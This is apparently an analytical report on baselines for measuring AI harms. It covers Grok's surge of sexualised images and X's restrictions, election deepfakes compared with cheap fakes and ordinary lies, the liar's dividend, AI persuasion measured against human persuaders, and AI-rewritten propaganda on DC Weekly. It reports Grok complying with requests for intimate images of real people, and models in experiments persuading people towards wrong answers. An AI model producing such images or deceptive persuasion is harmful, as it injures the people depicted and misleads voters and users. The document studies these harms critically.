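The Center used an AI tool to sort the images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and such tools can overcount. When Fontana and colleagues later used an AI model to find conversations in which Grok had made an intimate image of a real person on request, a human reviewer rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 the model flagged. The Center's task was easier, since it only had to judge what each picture showed, but the 3 million figure is still best treated as approximate. Conger and colleagues also used AI models and reviewed a selection of the results by hand.

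Neither total counts victims. Without the users' prompts, the Center couldn't tell an edited photo of a real woman from a picture of an invented one. Conger and colleagues sorted images by whether they showed women and were sexual, but didn't establish whether the women had consented. The totals also don't show how many pictures were made of each person.

As the pictures spread, X blamed the users who requested them. Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* that an X user called DogeDesigner had compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for what someone writes with it. Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

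The pen comparison implies its own baseline. If pens had been the only alternative, hardly any of Grok's users could have made something that looked like a photograph, because they would have had to draw it. Also, no one decides what a pen will write. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) lists decisions that xAI made about Grok, including marking some images as unsuitable for work and publishing them anyway, when the same detector could have blocked them. *Blame Everyone for Grok's Perverted Porn Problem*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator, called Grok "just a hammer" in some ways but still blamed both its users and its makers, because other image tools had safeguards.

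### What happened after the restrictions

X put Grok's images behind a paywall on 9 January (Conger and colleagues date this to the 8th) and banned editing real people into revealing clothing on 14 January. X said the ban applied to subscribers too.

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% by 13–14 January, while the share of images requested by verified users rose from 22% to nearly all. The fall came before or on the day of X's 14 January announcement, so the new rule can't account for all of it. X may have tightened the system earlier without saying so, or the paywall may have driven off most of the people who wanted such pictures. Interest may also have faded as the story aged.

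The restrictions were incomplete. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit pictures and undress people in them. Grok's separate website continued to produce much more explicit material than its X account had. Months later, WIRED still found explicit fakes of famous women among Grok's public creations, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

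Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X. After the company refused them research access, they sampled Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March and examined 50,041 conversations in which it had made an image. In 1,526 of them, or 3.05%, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%. The cases occurred throughout the five weeks.

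The Center's 65% covers every sexualised picture, while this 3% covers only explicit requests about real people that a human reviewer had confirmed, so the difference between them doesn't show that the restrictions removed nearly all of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues have no earlier figure measured the same way, and say they can't tell whether the abuse rose or fell. AI Forensics found a drop from half to under a tenth, which is better evidence that the abuse fell, although its data end in mid-January.

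### What the surge says about ease of use

The surge is a problem for arguments that use Photoshop as the baseline. Every tool in the comparison already existed in the autumn of 2025, and Grok could already undress people in images. If availability were what mattered, little should have changed at the end of December, but Grok's total image output rose about fourteenfold within days. The number of people able to make sexual fakes is evidently a poor guide to how many will make them.

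Oh's figures give a rough idea of how much of this could have been substitution. On the day she counted 6,700 images an hour from Grok, the other five leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 new ones an hour each, or about 400 in total. If Grok had already taken half of those sites' usual output, that would explain about 400 of its images an hour, or 6%. Oh couldn't count what people make on their own computers or in private apps, so the real share could be larger, but it would take a great deal of hidden output to explain most of the 6,700.

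For some women, the Grok images added to existing abuse. The influencer BBJess told The Star that websites had finally begun to take down undressed pictures of her when Grok started a new flood of them. Even a baseline that included all the older fakes would not have accounted for the new ones.

Defences on X were also poor. Maddie and her friends reported the images and never got an answer. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them within three weeks, by which time an undressed picture has done most of its harm. It quickly removed images that the researchers reported for breach of copyright.

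It is impossible to tell from the surge how much of it came from ease of use alone. Musk's posts came two days after the editing feature, and the nine quieter days that Conger and colleagues used for comparison included those two days. His publicity may therefore have contributed as much as the feature itself. X's head of product also reported record engagement in early January, so more people were there to try the feature. Because X restricted the tool after about ten days, nobody knows whether the surge would have faded on its own.

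A count of images also doesn't measure how harmful each one was. A skilled forger in 2015 might have made one convincing nude, while a typical Grok user made a bikini picture that everyone knew was fake. The nude may well have harmed the woman in it more. But the Grok picture appeared in front of the woman's followers, and ten more could arrive before she had reported the first. Grok images could therefore have been more or less harmful on average than Photoshopped ones, and the case against Grok rests mainly on how many images there were and how widely they were seen.

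### New offenders or old ones with new tools

Estimating how many sexual fakes a new tool adds requires separating people who would never have made one without it from people who only switched tools. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro came closest to studying this, although they looked at websites, not generators. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images, and a week later MrDeepfakes shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked deepfake sections on three other sites. As a counterfactual, they combined sections of the same sites devoted to other pornography, weighting them to match each deepfake section's activity before the shutdown. They attributed any later gap between the deepfake section and this combination to the two events.

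One site's deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than the blend predicted, and 111 more newly active contributors. A second site's section for AI-generated images gained about 103 posts and 11 contributors a week. Activity also rose on 4chan's request board, where 86% of sampled opening posts asked for sexual fakes, but the statistical evidence is weaker because there were so few boards to compare it with. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that offenders mostly moved and that the total also grew.

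The first half of that is easier to believe than the second. A "newly active" contributor was anyone who hadn't posted on that site for two months, so a man who had spent years on MrDeepfakes would look the same as a man posting his first fake. AI image tools also kept improving during 2025, so deepfake sections would probably have outgrown the rest of the pornography on these sites even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. A blend of sections without deepfakes can't correct for that. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that closing one service removes all of its output.

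Surveys should help, because they can reach people who never appear on a platform, but so far they mostly measure totals. Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them, as Bengio and colleagues report. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a figure of 22.6% from the same researchers for people who had experienced image-based sexual abuse of any kind, which includes the sharing of real pictures. Faked images were thus a small part of image-based sexual abuse, at least before the Grok surge.

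Young people report more contact with fakes. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced one. These are not victimisation rates, because a whole school can hear about one picture, and "experienced" could include seeing a deepfake of someone else.

None of these surveys can show how much sexual deepfake abuse generative AI has added beyond what Photoshop already made possible. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which notes how little research there is on faked images, defines their creation to include both AI generation and other digital alteration. That is a sensible way to count victims, but it combines AI images with Photoshopped ones. Victims often couldn't separate them anyway, since they may not know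 how someone made the picture, or that it exists. A survey would have to ask the people who make these images whether they had made them before, with what tools, and what they would have done if the newest tool had refused.

The best substitute is Fontana and colleagues' record of how often the same people came back. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. Of these, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth, an average of more than thirty each. If Grok refused them, the heavy users would probably look for another tool, while many of the 669 who appeared only once would probably not bother. A restriction would then remove most of the offenders but less than half of the images. This is a guess about motives, and some of those who appeared once were probably regulars, because a sample misses most of what any one user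 does. The users in the sample were also mostly paying customers by then, and many of the casual users whom a free button had attracted in the first week of January had presumably already gone.

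## Crude edits and ordinary lies as the baseline for election deepfakes

A sexual deepfake can harm the woman in it even if nobody believes it is real, but an election deepfake usually does damage only if it misleads voters. Politicians and their supporters misled voters long before AI, so the dispute is mostly about whether more realistic or cheaper fakes deceive anyone whom older kinds of lies would not have.

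The usual baseline is the cheap fake. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan popularised the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), a report for the research institute Data & Society. They used it for audio and video manipulated with cheap, widely available software or none at all, for instance by slowing a clip down, hiring a lookalike or passing off old footage as new. In 2019 someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe an Indian example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent would win.

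A false date is sometimes enough to make a real video misleading. In 2024 a clip of the British MP Rachael Maskell speaking in favour of migration spread on the right. Verdict reports that it looked AI-generated because her mouth didn't seem to match her words. The clip was real, but it came from a rally in 2015.

### The case that cheaper fakes add little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make the best-known argument that AI changes little about misinformation in *Misinformation reloaded?* They point out that misinformation is already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small group consumes most of it, typically strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, and they seek it out. If they can already get as much as they want, extra supply changes nothing. Attention is also limited, so a thousand new posts mostly compete with one another. Producers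 of misinformation usually aren't held back by a lack of realism either. Photoshop could already make a false picture look real, and a crude picture is enough if it supports a story that people want to believe.

Most people read far more reliable news than misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation roughly 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news for its net effect to favor misinformation.

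After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, re-examined the argument premise by premise. For AI to do harm by adding misinformation, it has to help liars more than honest publishers, the lies have to reach people, and people have to find them persuasive. Simon and Altay grant the first premise for the sake of argument and think the second is the main obstacle. On the third, they cite Kalla and Broockman (2017), who combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

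This is good evidence that political messages rarely change votes, but weaker evidence about fakes, because most campaign ads don't try to convince voters that a candidate said something she never said.

### Where cheap production could still matter

The point about demand doesn't cover unsolicited messages. For example, before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an impersonator could have recorded the same message, that to be fooled a recipient had to believe the president was calling in person, and that existing rules already covered the call. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million.

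The point about distribution applies best to people without an audience, and campaigns, governors and governments already have one. It also assumes that a better fake doesn't travel further, which is doubtful in at least one case. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Abdiaziz Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI said in October 2026 it had detected and stopped. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. Convincing writing got the published stories to readers the operatives could not have reached themselves.

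Critics of the sceptics also point to local races. Reporters quickly check a fake about a presidential candidate, but a fake about a school board candidate may be the only thing some voters ever see about her. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect in "data voids", where few other messages circulate, but they see no reason for it to have more effect there than genuine content. Some local races, though, have hardly any genuine content to compete with a fake. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their own analysis may apply best to close, polarised contests in which the main parties can reach voters equally well.

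Fakes in a language the propagandist doesn't speak raise a similar problem. A foreign propagandist who wanted to fake a speech in Bengali used to need a willing fluent speaker. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies and that they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere. Ingram's *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem* describes a video that a pro-government site in Bangladesh posted before the country's last election under Sheikh Hasina. In the video, made with a program that costs from $24 a month, an invented news anchor accused American diplomats of interfering. But cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes in Bangladesh by more than 20 to one, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, so older methods were still the main ones in that election.

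Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, an audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. The country's pre-election silence limited what the media could say about it. A skilled impersonator could have made the recording with enough time and practice, but a forger who can clone a voice in minutes can time the release so that nobody has a chance to reply. Audio also gives sceptical listeners no lips or hands to check. Šimečka's party came second, but no one has shown that the recording changed the result.

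Propagandists can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past moderation, according to the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). In the formula for harm, this lowers the share of items that defences stop. Simon and Altay's argument about attention still applies to the versions that get through, since people won't read more posts just because more exist.

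### What cheaper writing saves a propagandist

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much a propagandist could save by using a language model to write posts. The model saves money even if only about a quarter of its output is usable. For example, a worker might take four minutes to write a post and one minute to read and judge one from the model. If one in four is usable, the worker gets a usable post every four minutes either way, and any higher share saves time. This ignores the price of running the model. For a highly reliable model, Musser put the saving on content at up to 70%.

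Kapoor and colleagues note in their review of seven studies that Musser's analysis leaves out the cost of distribution, which includes maintaining accounts that look like real people and keeping social networks from noticing how those accounts behave. They add that Musser did not examine whether anyone wants such content, whether it works, or whether open models help it get past existing defences.

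The total saving therefore depends on the share of the budget spent on writing, which neither side gives. A 70% saving on writing cuts the total by 7% if writing takes 10% of the budget, and by 35% if it takes half. Kapoor and colleagues also assume that AI helps only with the writing. A model that can also run the accounts, replying to strangers and keeping up a persona for months, would lower the cost of distribution too.

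### Counting the election deepfakes of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan tested the sceptical view on all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. Both also wrote the paper that proposed the six steps, so their study is not an outside check on that approach. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and in another, a group of Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid reprisals. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces.

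For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars.

That estimate is their baseline, and it depends heavily on what counts as "similar". Donald Trump had shared images that falsely suggested that the singer Taylor Swift had endorsed him, along with pictures of her fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a forger could have pasted a slogan onto an existing photo of Swift, or that the campaign could have handed out free shirts at a rally. These would have carried the same message, so they are fair substitutes if the message is what matters. Kapoor and Narayanan also assume that the forger has a few hundred dollars and can quickly find a professional willing to fake a politician and keep quiet about it.

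The estimate is also for a single fake. At $300 each, a hundred fakes for a hundred local races would cost $30,000, which few local activists would pay, whereas an AI subscription costs less than one of those fakes. The Photoshop argument about sexual deepfakes has the same weakness, since it ignores how many people would make the effort. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people won't consume more misinformation just because there is more of it. Their conclusion depends on this claim, and the low cost of older methods hardly matters.

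Other counts compare what people actually did, so they don't need a judgement about what would have been possible. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the News Literacy Project, an American educational nonprofit, documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In India, one group of fact-checkers reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. Such ratios probably overstate the gap a little, because a fact-checker can expose a miscaptioned clip by finding the original, but a deepfake may have no original.

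The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Its researchers saw no sign that these had changed the results, but they reported that voters were becoming unsure which online content was real. Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan, the Institute counted only fakes that had spread widely, and it left open whether crude edits would have reached the same audience.

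All of these lists depend on somebody noticing and reporting a fake. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analyse 499 publicly reported incidents and warn that incident databases record single events and tend to miss harms that build up slowly. A gradual loss of trust in genuine footage would be one such harm.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Final spending was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the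 2026 midterms*), more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

This money was spent on promoting the ads, so it mainly measures distribution. Without AI, most of the sponsors would presumably have spent it on other ads, so the relevant baseline is the ad that each campaign would have run instead. Some of the AI ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed him reading out his old posts on X. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but the footage was fake. Without AI, the campaign could have had a narrator read the same posts over an unflattering photograph, as attack ads have done for decades. The deepfake added his face and voice, and perhaps the false impression that he had recently said these things aloud.

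Other ads would have been harder to make without AI. Xinhua describes one in which James Fishback, a Republican running for governor of Florida, hosts a party where Iranian leaders attack a Star of David with scimitars. Filming it would have required a cast and a set, and probably cost far more than a few hundred dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of what a fake costs without AI thus fits the voice clones and still pictures of 2024 better than the videos of 2026. But a cartoon would have made the same accusation, and the scene is so absurd that few viewers of either version would think the party had taken place.

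It is hard to say whether these ads worked. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), NPR's post-election report, notes that Republicans suffered heavy losses and that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won. These results are consistent with the ads having no effect, but they don't prove it. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, may have lost for reasons unrelated to advertising. A better test would randomly assign some areas to see an AI ad and others to see a conventional ad with the same accusation. Conventional ads achieve little, so the difference would probably be small.

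The campaigns' behaviour may also help explain why there were so few deceptive fakes in 2024. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that a lack of demand and the cost of reaching people limit misinformation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it for promotion rather than attacks, because they feared lawsuits and reputational damage. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of AI for a similar reason, but by June 2026 it saw signs that they were becoming less wary.

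If campaigns held back because they feared the reaction, deceptive fakes could multiply without any change in the technology or in what voters want. The midterms fit that explanation fairly well on the use of AI but less well on deception, since many of the ads were absurd or labelled. The Wesleyan researchers found a disclaimer on 48% of the ads in their May count. But they looked for AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers and for visuals that looked AI-made, so they were most likely to miss the best unlabelled fakes.

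### Whether video deceives more than text

Much of the worry about deepfakes rests on the idea that people believe what they see. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested this idea in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. In 2020 they ran two experiments with 5,750 Americans, using simulated news feeds. In the first, some participants saw a deepfake video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren appeared to say something scandalous. Others heard the same invented scandal in an audio recording or read it in a text headline. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but about as many believed the audio and the text.

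This is the cleanest baseline in the debate because the experiment itself included the comparison, so nobody had to guess what a forger would otherwise have done. It supports the sceptics on one point, the harm that a single item does once a person has seen it. The experiment could not show whether people would share the video more widely than the headline, because the researchers decided who saw what. The text also looked like a news headline, which made it more credible than most ordinary lies, such as an anonymous account's unsupported claim about a senator.

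The deepfakes were of 2020 quality, and today's video models make far better ones. The newer evidence, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026), reports that consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads to AI-generated ones. People can dislike an ad and still believe it, so this doesn't show whether Barari and his colleagues would get the same result now.

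In their second experiment, participants tried to tell real clips of politicians from deepfakes. Partisanship greatly affected accuracy, but only on the real clips. People were more likely to call real footage fake when it was embarrassing for their own side.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets when fakes are common enough to make a denial plausible. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there. Comparing deepfakes with cheap fakes one by one misses this harm because no fake is involved. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise the liar's dividend as a real danger but leave it out of their review.

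Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation, while others saw an apology or no response. After text reports, the false claim raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent. The false claim mostly failed when the evidence was a video. It did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

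Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the liar's dividend doesn't depend on AI. Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a 2005 recording of him boasting about groping women, years before generative AI was in wide use. Simon and his coauthors think partisanship and trust in the politician matter more than whether a fake is technically possible. The results for text support them, since anyone could always invent a written story and politicians could always deny a true one.

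Video, by contrast, still worked as evidence when Schiff and her colleagues ran their experiments, before ordinary people could generate convincing footage of a politician from a typed sentence. If video has become weaker evidence since then, that loss is a harm AI has added, even in elections where nobody makes an effective fake. To measure it, researchers would need to repeat the video experiments now and compare the results with the originals, allowing for changes in politics in between.

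For now the evidence of such a loss is indirect. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' fears that voters will start to doubt what is real. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that researchers at a conference just before the midterms presented survey data in which election officials worried that AI content would undermine trust in elections. Fears are weak evidence, because people who keep hearing that nothing can be trusted may say so in a survey and still believe most of what they see.

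Checking a doubtful clip isn't easy either. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots on election falsehoods. The chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether an embarrassing recording is genuine may therefore learn nothing, which helps a politician who has called it a deepfake.

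## Human writers as the baseline for AI propaganda

Governments and political groups paid people to write propaganda long before language models existed, so human writers are the obvious baseline for AI propaganda. But the human writers in a study may be online workers paid £12 an hour, champion debaters competing for a cash prize or Russian state propagandists. Many studies use no human writers and compare the effect of AI text with that of no message.

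Comparing AI with no message shows whether it persuades people at all. Comparing it with online workers shows whether it argues better than ordinary people, and comparing it with professionals shows whether a campaign could replace its staff. Comparing it with an operation's existing propaganda shows whether it adds anything. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin writes that recent chatbots have a consistently large effect when the alternative is no persuasion, a smaller one when it is a written message, and an uncertain advantage over a video ad. He thinks no baseline is right for every purpose, but that to learn how chatbots affect society, researchers should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have encountered.

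### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. One said that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. For each article, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence or two stating the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person gave their views on four of the topics without reading anything and on the other two after reading an article on each.

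Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. GPT-3 therefore raised agreement by about 19 points relative to a baseline of no article, but lowered it by about 4 points relative to the propaganda it would have replaced.

A little human help closed the gap. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the original propaganda. Rewriting the prompts in fluent English brought agreement to 46.4%. When Goldstein and colleagues combined the rewritten prompts with the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, well above the original. That figure probably overstates GPT-3's advantage, because they picked the best articles using the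 survey's own results, which partly reflect luck, and had only one human-written article per topic.

The originals weren't hard to match. Some had typing errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. They are still a good baseline because they are what the propagandists published. For *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI compared a later model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, a harder baseline to beat. The AI did better in three of the twelve comparisons but not overall.

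### Live persuaders

Later studies turned from articles to conversations, in which the persuader can answer objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms online for ten minutes. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and half of the opponents received personal details about that person, such as age, education and politics. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these details than when it was a human without them. Without the details, GPT-4 had no statistically reliable advantage over the human.

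The effect of the personal details has to be measured against GPT-4 without them, not against humans. Salvi and colleagues first reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without. Their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07), though the result against humans stands. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for GPT-4's targeted messages over its untargeted ones.

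*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Using participants' personal details added less than half a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added more than two points over just telling it to be persuasive.

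This study had no human persuaders. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by about 10.5 points compared with no persuasive conversation, but only 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model did. About two-thirds of the effect therefore didn't depend on conversation. Since a human might have written an equally persuasive message, the 10.5 points don't measure how much AI adds to what campaigns already do.

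Salvi's human opponents had nothing to gain by winning. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. They also paid the quiz takers for correct answers to the ten questions. Some people took the quiz alone, and others chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

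People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When persuaders argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62.4% with human persuaders and 55.1% with Claude. Claude lowered accuracy by 15 points compared with no persuader, but a paid human would have lowered it by about half as much.

Claude's lead also shrank by about a point with each question, from 13 points on the first. People who confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude became less willing to follow it afterwards, but rejecting a wrong answer from a human had no such effect. A single-question test would therefore have overstated Claude's advantage in a longer exchange. DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than the humans overall, though it was better at persuading people to choose wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the humans came from the earlier experiment.

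Studies comparing how persuasive AI and humans are have produced conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. Differences in the quality of the human writing are another likely reason.

### Better human opponents

In mid-2026 Tappin was still waiting for reliable evidence on trained and motivated humans. He then helped supply it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against five groups of people. The persuaders argued for positions on British policy in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a non-political chat.

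| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, 8 hours' paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
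| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the ordinary online workers could also win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's lead over those workers was twice its lead over coached debaters, so testing only online workers would have made its advantage look twice as large. Still, none of the 275 people in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The study therefore answers the objection that AI only beats people who aren't trying.

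The debaters had written about 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

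Propagandists have no reason to slow a chatbot down unless it has to pass for a person. In that case, an instant 300-word reply would reveal that it is an AI, and slowing it down may make its lead over a skilled human much smaller. People rated the slowed AI as more humanlike.

In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little money is at stake.

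Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This left the AI 1.5 points ahead. A study that measures opinion only at the end of the chat greatly overstates the influence that both the AI and its human baseline still have by an election several months later.

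### What makes a human baseline fair

A human baseline depends on who takes part and on their pay, tools and time, but reports often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that work with images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the AI's whole lead over coached debaters depended on its speed and the length of its replies, so a human score can be hard to interpret when the time limit isn't stated.

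The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* also suits persuasion studies. Under it, researchers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, researchers should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving humans the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI, and recruiting a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample suits the paper's purpose of measuring how close AI is to general human ability. It is less suitable for studying misuse, because propagandists hire writers rather than choosing them at random from the population.

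Identical conditions can also put the humans at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their 2026 experiments so that nobody could paste in AI text. The human persuaders therefore had to write every reply from scratch, while a real campaign worker could paste answers from a prepared file. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. With prepared answers, the persuaders might have made more claims, and the AI's lead might have been smaller.

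Studies of misuse would do better to start by asking who would write for a given propaganda operation if AI weren't available. Those people should then serve as the baseline, working with their usual tools and at their usual pay. By this test, Goldstein and colleagues chose a better baseline than most, because their human text came from real campaigns. For a small group that could never have paid a writer, "no message" may be the right baseline.

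### A propaganda site before and after AI

The Russian-linked website DC Weekly is a rare case in which researchers can see what propagandists do once they have a model. The site posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, and switched to AI in September 2023. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's articles from before the switch as its human baseline. The dataset contains 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023.

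The switch clearly happened on 20 September. Before then, every article was a near-exact copy of one from another outlet, mostly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit or the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still came from other outlets. One article carried a notice that GPT-3 had written it. Others included leaked notes about the slant the operators wanted, such as a cynical tone towards the US government.

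The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used an earlier, busier period as the baseline because the site had published much less in the two months before the switch to AI, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The range of topics also widened, probably because AI could translate Russian state media and add the desired slant to mainstream reports. Previously, the operators had to find articles that already had that slant.

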